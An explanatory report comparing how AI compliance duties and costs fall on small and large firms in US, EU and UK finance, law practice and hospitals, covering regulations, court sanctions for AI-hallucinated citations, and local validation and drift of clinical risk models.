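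SEC-registered investment advisers must have written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. These duties apply to firms of any size, although in a two-person firm one of the partners can be the compliance officer. Advisers must generally keep required records for five years, and brokers must keep business communications for at least three. An AI note-taker complicates record-keeping, much as an AI scribe does in a medical practice, because the firm has to decide which recordings, transcripts and summaries are required records.

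In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest created by predictive technology. The rule would have added duties specific to that technology, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The SEC has been firmer about what advisers claim. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two small advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false or misleading statements about their use of AI. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. The duty costs little to meet, since a firm can comply by describing its tools accurately and keeping evidence for its claims.

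Small firms got extra time to meet one costlier set of duties. In 2024 the SEC amended Regulation S-P, its rule on customer privacy. Brokers and advisers now need a written plan for data breaches, must notify affected customers, usually within 30 days, and must oversee service providers that handle customer information. The rule covers AI vendors that receive client data, though it does not mention AI. The compliance date was set at December 3, 2025 for larger firms, including advisers managing at least $1.5 billion, and June 3, 2026 for smaller ones. The extra six months do not lower the fixed cost of complying, but they may give vendors and consultants time to produce templates that small firms can buy.

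### Europe chose a law, Britain did not

The European Union's AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, except for detecting fraud. The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A lender that buys the system is a deployer, the Act's word for a professional user, and has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious problems. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

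Lenders that use AI to score individuals must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers who may be harmed and what the lender will do if they are. Its cost is mostly fixed because the questions do not change with the number of loans. A lender can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases.

The Act has no general exemption for small deployers. It spares financial firms some duplication, since a bank that meets EU rules on internal governance also satisfies the Act's duty to monitor the system. A lender that builds its own scoring model takes on the provider's duties as well, so a small lender has a reason to buy its scores from a vendor. Buying lowers the lender's compliance cost and makes it more likely that many lenders will rely on the same model. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for credit scoring and similar uses from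 August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers, has said it does not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of the business. The Bank of England's principles on model risk, in force since 2024, cover only banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which excludes most small banks. A small British lender therefore has no separate AI paperwork to complete, but it must be able to show that its credit scoring treats customers fairly.

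### Published costs

Few published figures compare what AI compliance costs small and large financial firms. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that users of a high-risk system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. That would be 0.25 to 0.4 percent of yearly expenses for a lender that spends €2 million a year. The estimate does not vary with the size of the user, and it leaves out the fundamental-rights assessment, which legislators added later. The Commission estimated that a vendor would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for a typical system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification.

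Figures for banking regulation as a whole show a gap between small and larger banks. In *Scale Matters* (2016), Dahl, Meyer and Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported that compliance made up 8.7 percent of non-interest expenses at banks with under $100 million in assets, and 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. Trebbi and colleagues found the opposite pattern among firms of this size, probably in part because their measure omits services that firms buy from outsiders. The bankers in the St. Louis survey reported their own costs and may have had reason to overstate them. The percentages also cover far more than AI, so they indicate how unevenly compliance costs can fall on banks but not how large AI compliance costs will be.

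### How much of this is law

US law requires almost no AI-specific work from small financial firms. Their binding duties, such as giving reasons to rejected borrowers, supervising staff and protecting client data, apply whether or not they use AI. In the EU, from December 2027, even small lenders that use AI to score individuals will have AI-specific legal duties.

American examiners have more influence on small banks than the law does, but they have also been easing off. Since January 2026, the OCC has dropped community bank examination activities that no statute or regulation requires. In August, the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism, saying they could obstruct oversight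 of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). If a later administration agrees, small banks could face heavier demands without any change in the law.

Partner banks may ask more of small online lenders than examiners do. Many of these lenders have no bank charter and make loans through a bank that has one. Under the proposed vendor guidance, the bank would remain liable for what the lender does in regulated activities. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) warns financial technology firms not to expect less scrutiny from their banks. A lender with ten employees does not benefit from the $30 billion threshold if its partner is a large bank that applies its own standards to every firm it works with.

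Insurers have so far affected small firms mainly by limiting what they cover. According to the American Banker column, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies since January 1, 2026, and vendors cap their own liability at twelve months of fees. A bank that pays $20,000 a year for a tool could then recover no more than $20,000 from the vendor, however many customers the tool harmed. The exclusions matter less to financial advisers, because claims over bad advice usually come under a separate professional liability policy. If insurers began to exclude AI from those policies too, or to require proof of AI controls before renewing them, small advisers would face strong pressure to comply even if no regulator demanded it.

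## What AI duties demand of law firms

American lawyers answer to ethics rules, which each state adopts and enforces mostly against individuals, and to the judges who read their filings. No examiner checks how law firms test their AI tools. Neither the ethics rules nor the courts apply a size threshold like the $30 billion one in the banking guidance, so a solo practitioner owes clients and courts the same duties as a partner in a firm of two thousand.

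### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organization, writes model ethics rules that nearly every state follows in some form. In July 2024 its ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, which applies those rules to generative AI. The opinion is not binding by itself, but it is the natural starting point for state bars and courts.

To be competent under the opinion, a lawyer must reasonably understand what a particular tool can do and where it fails, and must keep that understanding current. The lawyer must also check the tool's output, and how closely depends on the tool and the task.

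Confidentiality takes more preparation. Before typing client information into a tool, a lawyer has to consider who else might see it, inside and outside the firm. The committee expects lawyers to read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or to consult someone who has. If the tool learns from what users enter, the client must give informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a commentator's account of recent AI misconduct by lawyers, reports that the US Justice Department found one of its own attorneys had uploaded two documents covered by a protective order to a public AI platform.

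A lawyer must tell the client about the use of AI if the client asks, if the use requires consent, if the output will influence a significant decision in the case, or if the use affects the fee. The firm's managers must set clear policies on permitted uses and make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff are trained and follow the policies.

The rules on fees determine who pays these costs. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the 15 minutes spent prompting a tool to draft a pleading and for the time needed to check the draft. The lawyer generally may not charge for learning to use a tool that will serve many clients. An hourly firm can therefore pass much of its variable cost to clients, while its owners pay for the policy and the training. Lawyers who work for a share of the award, as many plaintiffs' lawyers do, cannot bill clients for either kind of cost.

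### What courts and bar associations have added

Courts have mostly applied an old rule to AI use. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which many states copy, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A magistrate judge's January 2026 guidelines for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, apply the rule equally to lawyers and to people who represent themselves.

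Some courts want more. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. In a 2025 Delaware case, the court wanted filers to identify the parts of a filing that AI had created and confirm that a person had reviewed it, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. State bars have also published guidance, including a comprehensive advisory opinion from Washington State's bar.

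England has put more weight on management. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources and that guidance alone was not enough to stop misuse. It called for practical measures from managing partners and heads of chambers, the groups in which most barristers work, and warned that judges in later cases would ask whether those leaders had acted. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), compiled by a barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October.

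American penalties have been modest in most cases. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a reply brief that she had drafted largely with AI and not verified, and considered her lack of candor in explaining it. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a federal court in Oregon fined a lead lawyer $15,500 using a formula from the state's Court of Appeals, which sets $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The federal court also dismissed the clients' claims and made their side pay the other side's legal fees for two rounds of briefing.

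Courts sometimes penalize AI misuse by ordering governance measures. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer at a plaintiffs' firm to take a course on generative AI and to create "clear procedures" to prevent further errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). A firm that has put off this fixed compliance work may have to do it later under a court order.

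### One brief, from draft to filing

Suppose a solo lawyer wants an AI tool to write the first draft of her opposition to a motion to dismiss. Before using the tool for any client, she reads its terms, decides what she may enter and writes a short policy. She repeats these steps only when the tool changes.

A lawyer preparing a brief enters the facts into an AI tool without the client's name and gets a draft that cites twenty court decisions. She must check whether each decision exists, contains the quoted words, supports the point in her brief and has been overruled by a later court. Software can do some of this, and the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools that compare AI's work with court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks 2026) describes errors that range from invented cases to arguments that subtly damage the client's position. A program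 can easily find an invented case, but judging whether a real case supports an argument usually means reading it. Finally, she checks whether the judge requires a disclosure about AI, then signs and files the brief.

The table uses invented figures to compare her with a firm of 100 lawyers. Every lawyer files twenty briefs a year with twenty citations each, and each citation takes ten minutes to check. The large firm spends ten times as long as she does on its policy and tool reviews.

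| Hours per year | Grows with | Solo lawyer | Firm of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and tool review | Tools | 30 | 300 |
| Training | Lawyers | 3 | 300 |
| Checking citations | Briefs | 67 | 6,667 |
| Total | | 100 | 7,267 |
| Hours per brief | | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The solo lawyer spends about 1.4 times as long on each brief as the large firm does, while the small bank in the earlier credit model example spent nearly six times as long on each application as the large bank. Banks and hospitals also need many cases to validate a model, but a solo lawyer can check a citation as conclusively as a firm of a thousand can.

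This supports the idea that AI compliance favors size less in law than in medicine, though the ratio somewhat understates the small firm's disadvantage. Both firms spend many hours on checking, which obscures a gap of about 27 hours a year per lawyer, however many briefs they file. At $300 an hour, that gap comes to $8,100. A solo lawyer who cut the policy and tool review to ten hours would narrow it to seven hours. Lawyers always had to read the cases they cited, so much of the checking predates AI, and only part of the 67 hours comes from using the new tools.

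A large firm might save on the checking by giving it to cheaper staff, but Delaware's Court of Chancery has limited that saving. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) held that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is nondelegable, so the lawyer who signs cannot meet it by relying on a paralegal or a program.

### Whose errors reach the courts

The main record of failed checking is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. It leaves out allegations and errors that no judge mentioned. The database held 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill (2026). *Meet the researcher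 tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that the total had reached 2,334 by November 23.

The number of new cases may be falling. The count was 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin credits better AI tools and told Robert that, all things considered, there are not many cases. But the counts for recent quarters will probably rise, because some decisions are added to the database late. Its total grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, more than all the cases it then had for the fourth quarter.

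Most of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, covers the US cases involving lawyers or paralegals that the database listed by October 9, 2025. She removed three that did not belong, leaving 114, with court orders dating from June 2023. She read the orders or dockets to identify the lawyers responsible, then looked up the size of their firms on websites and in directories, sometimes guessing that a lawyer worked alone. Several cases involved more than one firm, so the total came to 129 firms, including two government offices.

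Solo practices made up 65 of the 129 and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 51, together 90 percent. Eleven private firms were larger. Five lawyers, all from solo or small firms, accounted for 12 of the 114 cases, but counting each of them once lowers the share only to 89 percent. About half of the orders that named a tool involved ChatGPT.

Most American lawyers in private practice work in small firms, so Pfefferkorn's sample does not show that small firms are nine times as careless. The American Bar Foundation's count for 2005 put 49 percent of private practitioners in solo practice and about 75 percent in firms of 20 or fewer. The count is old, and it includes lawyers who never go to court. If it is roughly right, solo lawyers appeared in the sample about as often as their numbers would predict, while lawyers in firms of 2 to 25 appeared more often and those in larger firms less often. On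 the same assumption, a lawyer in a solo or small practice was about 3.5 times as likely to appear as one in a larger firm.

A better comparison would use the number of briefs each group files. Many large-firm lawyers work on deals, and large firms often put several lawyers on one brief, so small firms probably file more than 75 percent of all briefs. If they file 80 percent, a small-firm brief was 2.6 times as likely to end up in the sample as a large-firm brief. If they file 90 percent, it was only 1.2 times as likely.

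Small firms, however, report less AI use than large ones. If they also wrote a smaller share of their briefs with AI, the comparison above understates their error rate per AI-assisted brief. In the ABA's 2024 technology survey, published in 2025, about 18 percent of solo lawyers and 46 percent of those in firms of 100 or more reported using AI tools. AffiniPay, which sells payment software to law firms, surveyed more than 2,800 legal professionals for its 2025 report and found that about 20 percent of firms with 50 or fewer lawyers had adopted generative AI, against 39 percent of larger ones. But the AffiniPay survey also found that 31 percent of respondents used generative AI personally, more than the 21 percent whose firms had adopted it, and a solo lawyer with a ChatGPT account may not count that as adoption. The gap in use may also have narrowed since. Hicks cites a 2026 survey by the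 same company, now called 8am, in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI at work.

None of these figures measures whether a firm has a written AI policy, which matters more for compliance costs than AI use does. A firm can count as a user whether it has an AI committee or just one associate who uses ChatGPT without telling anyone.

The sample may also be skewed because opposing lawyers find many of the errors. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56 percent of Pfefferkorn's cases and defense lawyers in 31 percent. A solo lawyer who sues a corporation often faces a large firm with the staff to check every citation. The same error might go unnoticed in a dispute between two solo lawyers.

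Small firms probably still make more AI errors per brief, but by much less than the 90 percent figure suggests. One lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware that he had used language models to ease the workload at his smaller firm. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, blamed a limited subscription to legal research services. The errors are weak evidence of consolidation, because they show lawyers skipping the checks, which is one of the cheaper responses to a compliance cost, and few lawyers close over a fine of a few thousand dollars. One exception may be a family-court lawyer who appeared in four cases within 30 days and, Pfefferkorn notes, was reportedly winding down his practice.

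### What policies failed to prevent

On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known law firms, filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner noticed errors in the citations. In an April 18 letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that some were AI hallucinations and attached a schedule of corrections. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities.

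Sullivan & Cromwell had already done the fixed part of compliance. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm's lawyers could use generative AI only after completing two training modules, and that the firm tracked completion. The partner who wrote the apology letter conceded that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" and that its separate citation review also missed the errors, some of which seemed to come from manual mistakes. The controls on who could use the tools did not ensure that someone read the cases before the firm filed the motion.

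The Delaware case casts even more doubt on the value of AI governance. The partner who signed the brief chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a large Wilmington firm. He was leading a pilot of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and he used it to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking them. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

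Vice Chancellor Will ordered the partner and his firm to explain themselves. Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, so she asked for the firm's written AI policies, how it had communicated them, and what training and safeguards it had. The firm's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Brinsa reports that in November she accepted this as exceptional circumstances and did not sanction the firm. The partner had to pay $2,500 himself.

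The policy did protect somebody, which gives larger firms a reason, largely unrelated to accuracy, to spend on governance. A solo lawyer gets no such benefit because the signer and the firm are the same person. For a firm of five partners, a written policy might be worth having for this protection alone.

Large firms can also pass errors to one another. In a 2025 insurance case in California, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at the much larger K&L Gates, who used it in a brief without knowing that AI had produced it. A special master, a private lawyer appointed by the court to manage the dispute, ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. With more lawyers working on the brief, each had a reason to assume that someone else had checked it.

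### What clients and insurers ask

Size may matter more in meeting private clients' demands. Large companies often send their outside lawyers security questionnaires about how the firm encrypts data, who can see it and what happens after a breach. The Association of Corporate Counsel published model security requirements in 2017, well before generative AI. Companies can add questions about which AI tools a firm uses, whether the vendor trains models on client data and whether the firm has a written AI policy.

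Most of the answers are the same for every client, so the first questionnaire takes far more work than the hundredth. Suppose a firm needs 40 hours to assemble its evidence and another 5 for each client that asks. A ten-lawyer firm with one such client spends 45 hours, worth $13,500 at $300 an hour. If that client pays it $50,000 a year, the work uses up 27 percent of that revenue. A firm with 200 such clients spends 5.2 hours on each, or $1,560. This cost structure is much closer to the small bank's than to the solo lawyer's in the example of the brief.

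A client can also require an outside audit or a security certificate, which a small firm may not be able to afford for a single client. The firm would then lose the work even if no ethics rule required either one. How often this happens because of AI is unknown, and it cannot affect most solo lawyers directly, because people who need a divorce or defense lawyer do not vet firms this way. Small firms that compete with large ones for corporate clients are the most exposed. Joining a larger firm would solve the problem for them at once, though firms merge for many other reasons.

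Malpractice insurers have begun to ask about AI when lawyers apply for or renew policies. A firm that cannot describe its controls might pay more, and preparing the answers is another mostly fixed cost. In 2025 at least one US insurer, W. R. Berkley, drafted an exclusion for claims arising from AI, intended for professional liability and other policies, but it is unclear whether the insurers that cover lawyers will follow. Malpractice insurers have limited power to force lawyers out, since only Oregon and Idaho require lawyers in private practice to carry malpractice insurance. Elsewhere a solo lawyer can practice without it, although some clients will refuse to hire her.

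## What AI duties demand of hospitals and medical practices

Hospitals cannot check their AI tools as conclusively as a lawyer can check a citation. Software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill may work well where its developers tested it but badly elsewhere, and it may get worse from one year to the next. Each hospital therefore has to repeat much of the checking on its own patients, as a bank does with its own loans.

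### One risk score, from request to retirement

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that estimates each patient's risk of dying within a year, so that doctors can ask the patients at highest risk what care they would want. The work starts with intake, when staff record what the tool is for, which data it uses, which decisions it may influence and who is responsible for it. They also choose a threshold, the estimated risk above which the tool flags a patient. Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software, sells a model of this kind with preset thresholds of 15 and 45 percent. The lower threshold finds more of the patients who need the conversation but also flags more who do not.

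The next step is local validation, which tests the model on the hospital's own patients. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Stanford did this for Epic's model and one built at Stanford. Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care. If the doctor answered no, the team counted the patient as one the model should flag.

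The team also had to decide how many patients to include. They wanted to know, to within about 30 percent, whether the model predicted as many high-risk patients as the doctors identified. If p is the share of patients who are at high risk, their sample sizes fit the formula

44(1 − p)/p.

In primary care they expected p to be 20 percent, which gives 176 patients. On the cancer ward they expected 70 percent and needed only 19. The formula does not depend on hospital size, so a small hospital needs as many patients as Stanford does. For a condition that affects 2 percent of patients, the formula gives 2,156, which would take a hospital that admits 1,000 patients a year more than two years to collect.

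When Epic's model flagged a patient, the doctors usually agreed, but it missed most of the patients they were worried about. Epic's model caught 37 percent of them in primary care, where the team used the lower threshold, 27 percent on the cancer ward and 20 percent on the general wards. Stanford's own model caught 89 percent on the cancer ward and 69 percent on the general wards. The comparison probably favors Stanford's model, because the doctors could see its flags while they answered and one of them occasionally looked.

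The bias check repeats the test for separate groups of patients. Among the cancer patients whom doctors considered at high risk, 22 were Hispanic with their race recorded as "other". Epic's model flagged two of the 22, and none of the 13 men among them. This would give a hospital good reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the model underestimated the risk, because the doctors' own answers could be biased. Several other groups had fewer than ten patients, too few to support any conclusion, and a small hospital would have that problem with most groups.

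Before the tool goes live, the hospital trains its staff and decides what doctors should do when the tool flags a patient. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, researchers commonly suggest that hospitals also decide in advance what they will monitor, how often, and when they would restrict, suspend or retire the tool. A hospital might decide to switch the tool off if it misses more than half of the patients it should flag. Retiring a tool also takes work, because staff must disconnect it from the patient record and find another way to do its job.

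### Why each hospital has to keep checking

A model learns from the records of particular patients treated by particular staff. The patterns it learns may not hold at another hospital, which may have older patients, order different tests or record diagnoses differently. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored 0.63 on a common measure of accuracy when outside researchers tested it, far below the performance Epic had advertised. A result of 0.63 means that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

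An algorithm's performance can also change over time at a single hospital, which researchers call drift. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life care with patients who have at least a 10 percent risk of dying within 180 days. A routine check found that during the pandemic it had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. The lead researcher said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation a patient needed.

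In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied 237,336 appointments from before and during the pandemic. The share that the algorithm flagged as high-risk fell from 34.7 to 28.2 percent, though patients died at about the same rate as before. This drop of 6.5 points is probably the source of the 7. The increase in missed patients is more worrying. For every 1,000 appointments with patients who would die within 180 days, the algorithm missed 410 before the pandemic and 575 in the second half of 2020.

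The algorithm, which nobody had changed, used 159 items from the previous six months of each patient's record. During the pandemic, patients moved to video appointments and had fewer blood tests. The average estimated risk was 14.0 percent for patients with recent test results and 1.5 percent for those without, so a very sick patient who stayed at home could get a low risk estimate.

*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the published version of the study, reports that the usual overall measures of accuracy did not decline markedly. A hospital that tracked only those measures could easily have overlooked the problem.

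Drift can also produce false alarms. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a score the Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Parikh said the share of flagged veterans who went on to be hospitalized or die fell by 4 percent over five years, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms by 2021. The Veterans Health Administration can check for this drift once for all its hospitals, while an independent hospital has to do its own checking.

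Some drift happens because the tool works. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the patient does not get worse, and the alert looks mistaken in the record. Bielick and colleagues cite a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions made the model less accurate. They also cite a study of 1.83 million records in which the performance of four models declined gradually, most noticeably at about one year. This suggests that hospitals should repeat their validation at least yearly.

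Hospitals can hire outside help for only some of this work. CHAI, the alliance that wrote the 2025 hospital guidance with the Joint Commission, certifies companies that test AI models for developers. Initially, these companies could not test a model on a health system's own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. A hospital that wanted such a test had to arrange it separately.

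### What the checking costs

Stanford's audit of two AI models is the best-known measurement of this work. Lu and colleagues counted 344 hours, with 145 for primary care, 88 for the cancer ward and 111 for the general wards. KFF Health News reported that the audit took 115 hours over eight to ten months, but 115 hours is the average for one department. Analyzing the data took 48 hours on average. Recruiting doctors took about as long in the two departments where it was necessary, and half of that time was spent organizing gifts of chocolate. The doctors then needed only 6 or 7 hours to answer the questions. The team estimated that it could repeat an audit in about 75 hours.

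Newer tools can take much more effort. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports the time and money spent testing an AI agent that drafts notes inside the patient record. Twenty evaluators spent 919 hours over five months, mostly writing and checking criteria for a good note, and the computing cost $25,334. Much of this was needed only once, but testing each new version of the agent cost about $3,600 in computing.

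DiMe, a nonprofit that promotes digital medicine, has published a hypothetical first-year budget of more than $800,000 for a sepsis prediction tool. Most of that is for the license, equipment and technical setup. The item closest to a compliance cost is $180,000 a year for specialist staff.

The table converts these figures to a cost per physician. It assumes that analysts cost $100 an hour and clinicians $150, and that a group of five physicians and a group of 500 do the same work on one tool.

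| Work on one tool | Total | Per physician, group of 5 | Per physician, group of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's audit of one department, first time | $11,500 | $2,300 | $23 |
| The same audit, repeated | $7,500 | $1,500 | $15 |
| Full evaluation of the note-drafting agent | $163,000 | $32,600 | $326 |
| Computing to test a new version of the agent | $3,600 | $720 | $7 |
| Specialist staff for the sepsis tool, per year (hypothetical) | $180,000 | $36,000 | $360 |

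No five-doctor practice would commission the full evaluation of the agent, which took 20 evaluators, but a developer can do it once for all its customers. Stanford's audit is a more realistic model for a small practice. It would cost $2,300, or about 0.5 percent of one physician's revenue, assuming $500,000 a year. That would hardly make a practice sell, although auditing ten tools a year would cost nearly 5 percent of that revenue.

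A small group would need more hours than Stanford spent on its audit. Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, KFF Health News reported. Stanford's audit suggests that he exaggerated, but its team already had patient records in a standard research format, a daily list of hospital patients, and a colleague with permission to extract the Epic model's predictions. Five of the ten people at Stanford who received the results named lack of access to data as a barrier to doing such audits routinely. A five-doctor practice would probably have to pay for that access or do without it.

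Supporting a tool's users is a separate expense that rises more closely in line with their number. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that offered an AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians and needed a ten-person team for setup, training and troubleshooting. If each team member costs $150,000 a year, that is about $625 per clinician. At the same ratio, a group of 500 would need about two people. A group of five would need about 2% of one person's time, so in practice a doctor or the office manager does the work between other tasks.

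A vendor can charge every practice the same rate. Natarajan and colleagues report that one widely used scribe costs $0.25 per session, with each office visit counted as one session. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day on 220 days a year would pay $1,100 a year, whether the group has five doctors or 500. Any disadvantage for the small practice would then come from the work surrounding the tool.

*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of the research, found that formal economic evaluations of AI were rare and that the usual models for estimating its savings often omit the cost of continuous monitoring and retraining. A small hospital that relies on an estimate that omits these costs may buy a tool it cannot afford to keep checking.

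### What hospitals report

Predictive AI is software that estimates a patient's risk or sorts patients into groups. Federal researchers Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71 percent of US hospitals used it within their patient records in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. In 2024, 86 percent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals, meaning those outside any such system, whoever owns them. The gap barely changed from 2023, when the figures were 81 and 31 percent.

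Fixed costs that deter small hospitals could explain this pattern, but so could other factors. Ninety percent of hospitals that used the leading record vendor's software had predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of the rest. Eighty percent of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record vendor, while about half used models from other companies and half had built some themselves. Independent hospitals may lack predictive AI mainly because their record software comes without it. The survey's published figures do not separate the effect of software from that of size or ownership.

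Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82 percent said they had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, 74 percent had done so for bias, and 79 percent had monitored models after introducing them. Fewer did this for all or most of their models, with 71 percent evaluating them for accuracy, 57 percent evaluating them for bias and 58 percent monitoring them. Almost none reported doing no checks, but 15 percent of respondents, typically chief information officers, did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias.

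It is hard to tell from these answers how thorough the checks were. A hospital that read a vendor's report and one that repeated Stanford's audit could both say that they had evaluated a model. Bielick and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted only local evaluation and found lower rates, 61 percent for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. Well-resourced health systems did more local evaluation than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas.

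In the federal survey, 66 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force for it, and 74 percent held more than one group or person accountable. A hospital that joins a system can often use the system's committee and record software, which removes two possible obstacles.

### What the law requires

Almost none of this work is a legal duty. The closest is a 2024 HHS rule against discrimination in health care. Since May 2025, providers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The rule covers nearly every practice that accepts Medicare or Medicaid. It does not prescribe a test, and HHS said it would expect more from a large hospital with its own IT department than from a small provider. A two-doctor practice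 might comply by listing its tools, asking vendors what data they use and keeping the answers, which is much less than Stanford's bias check involves.

State laws mostly require disclosure. California, for example, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to put a notice on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. A careful doctor would review them anyway. The cost of complying grows with the number of messages, so small practices have no particular disadvantage.

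Several federal agencies share oversight of medical AI. The FDA reviews AI-enabled medical devices before manufacturers sell them and had authorized more than 1,451 by the end of 2025, according to Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Other agencies set rules for record software, privacy and Medicare payment, but no agency follows a tool from approval through daily use. The review lists weak monitoring after sale and hospitals' unequal capacity to govern AI among four main gaps in regulation.

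The guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI covers many of the same duties but is not legally binding. Its seven elements include monitoring, bias assessment, staff training and confidential reporting of AI safety problems to an independent organization. It allows small hospitals to do without a separate AI team and to rely on monitoring tools from their vendors.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying organizations that meet its standards for AI. Any healthcare organization can apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it, and the certificate covers the organization rather than its AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes the program as being for hospitals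 and health systems, so medical practices may have less use for it.

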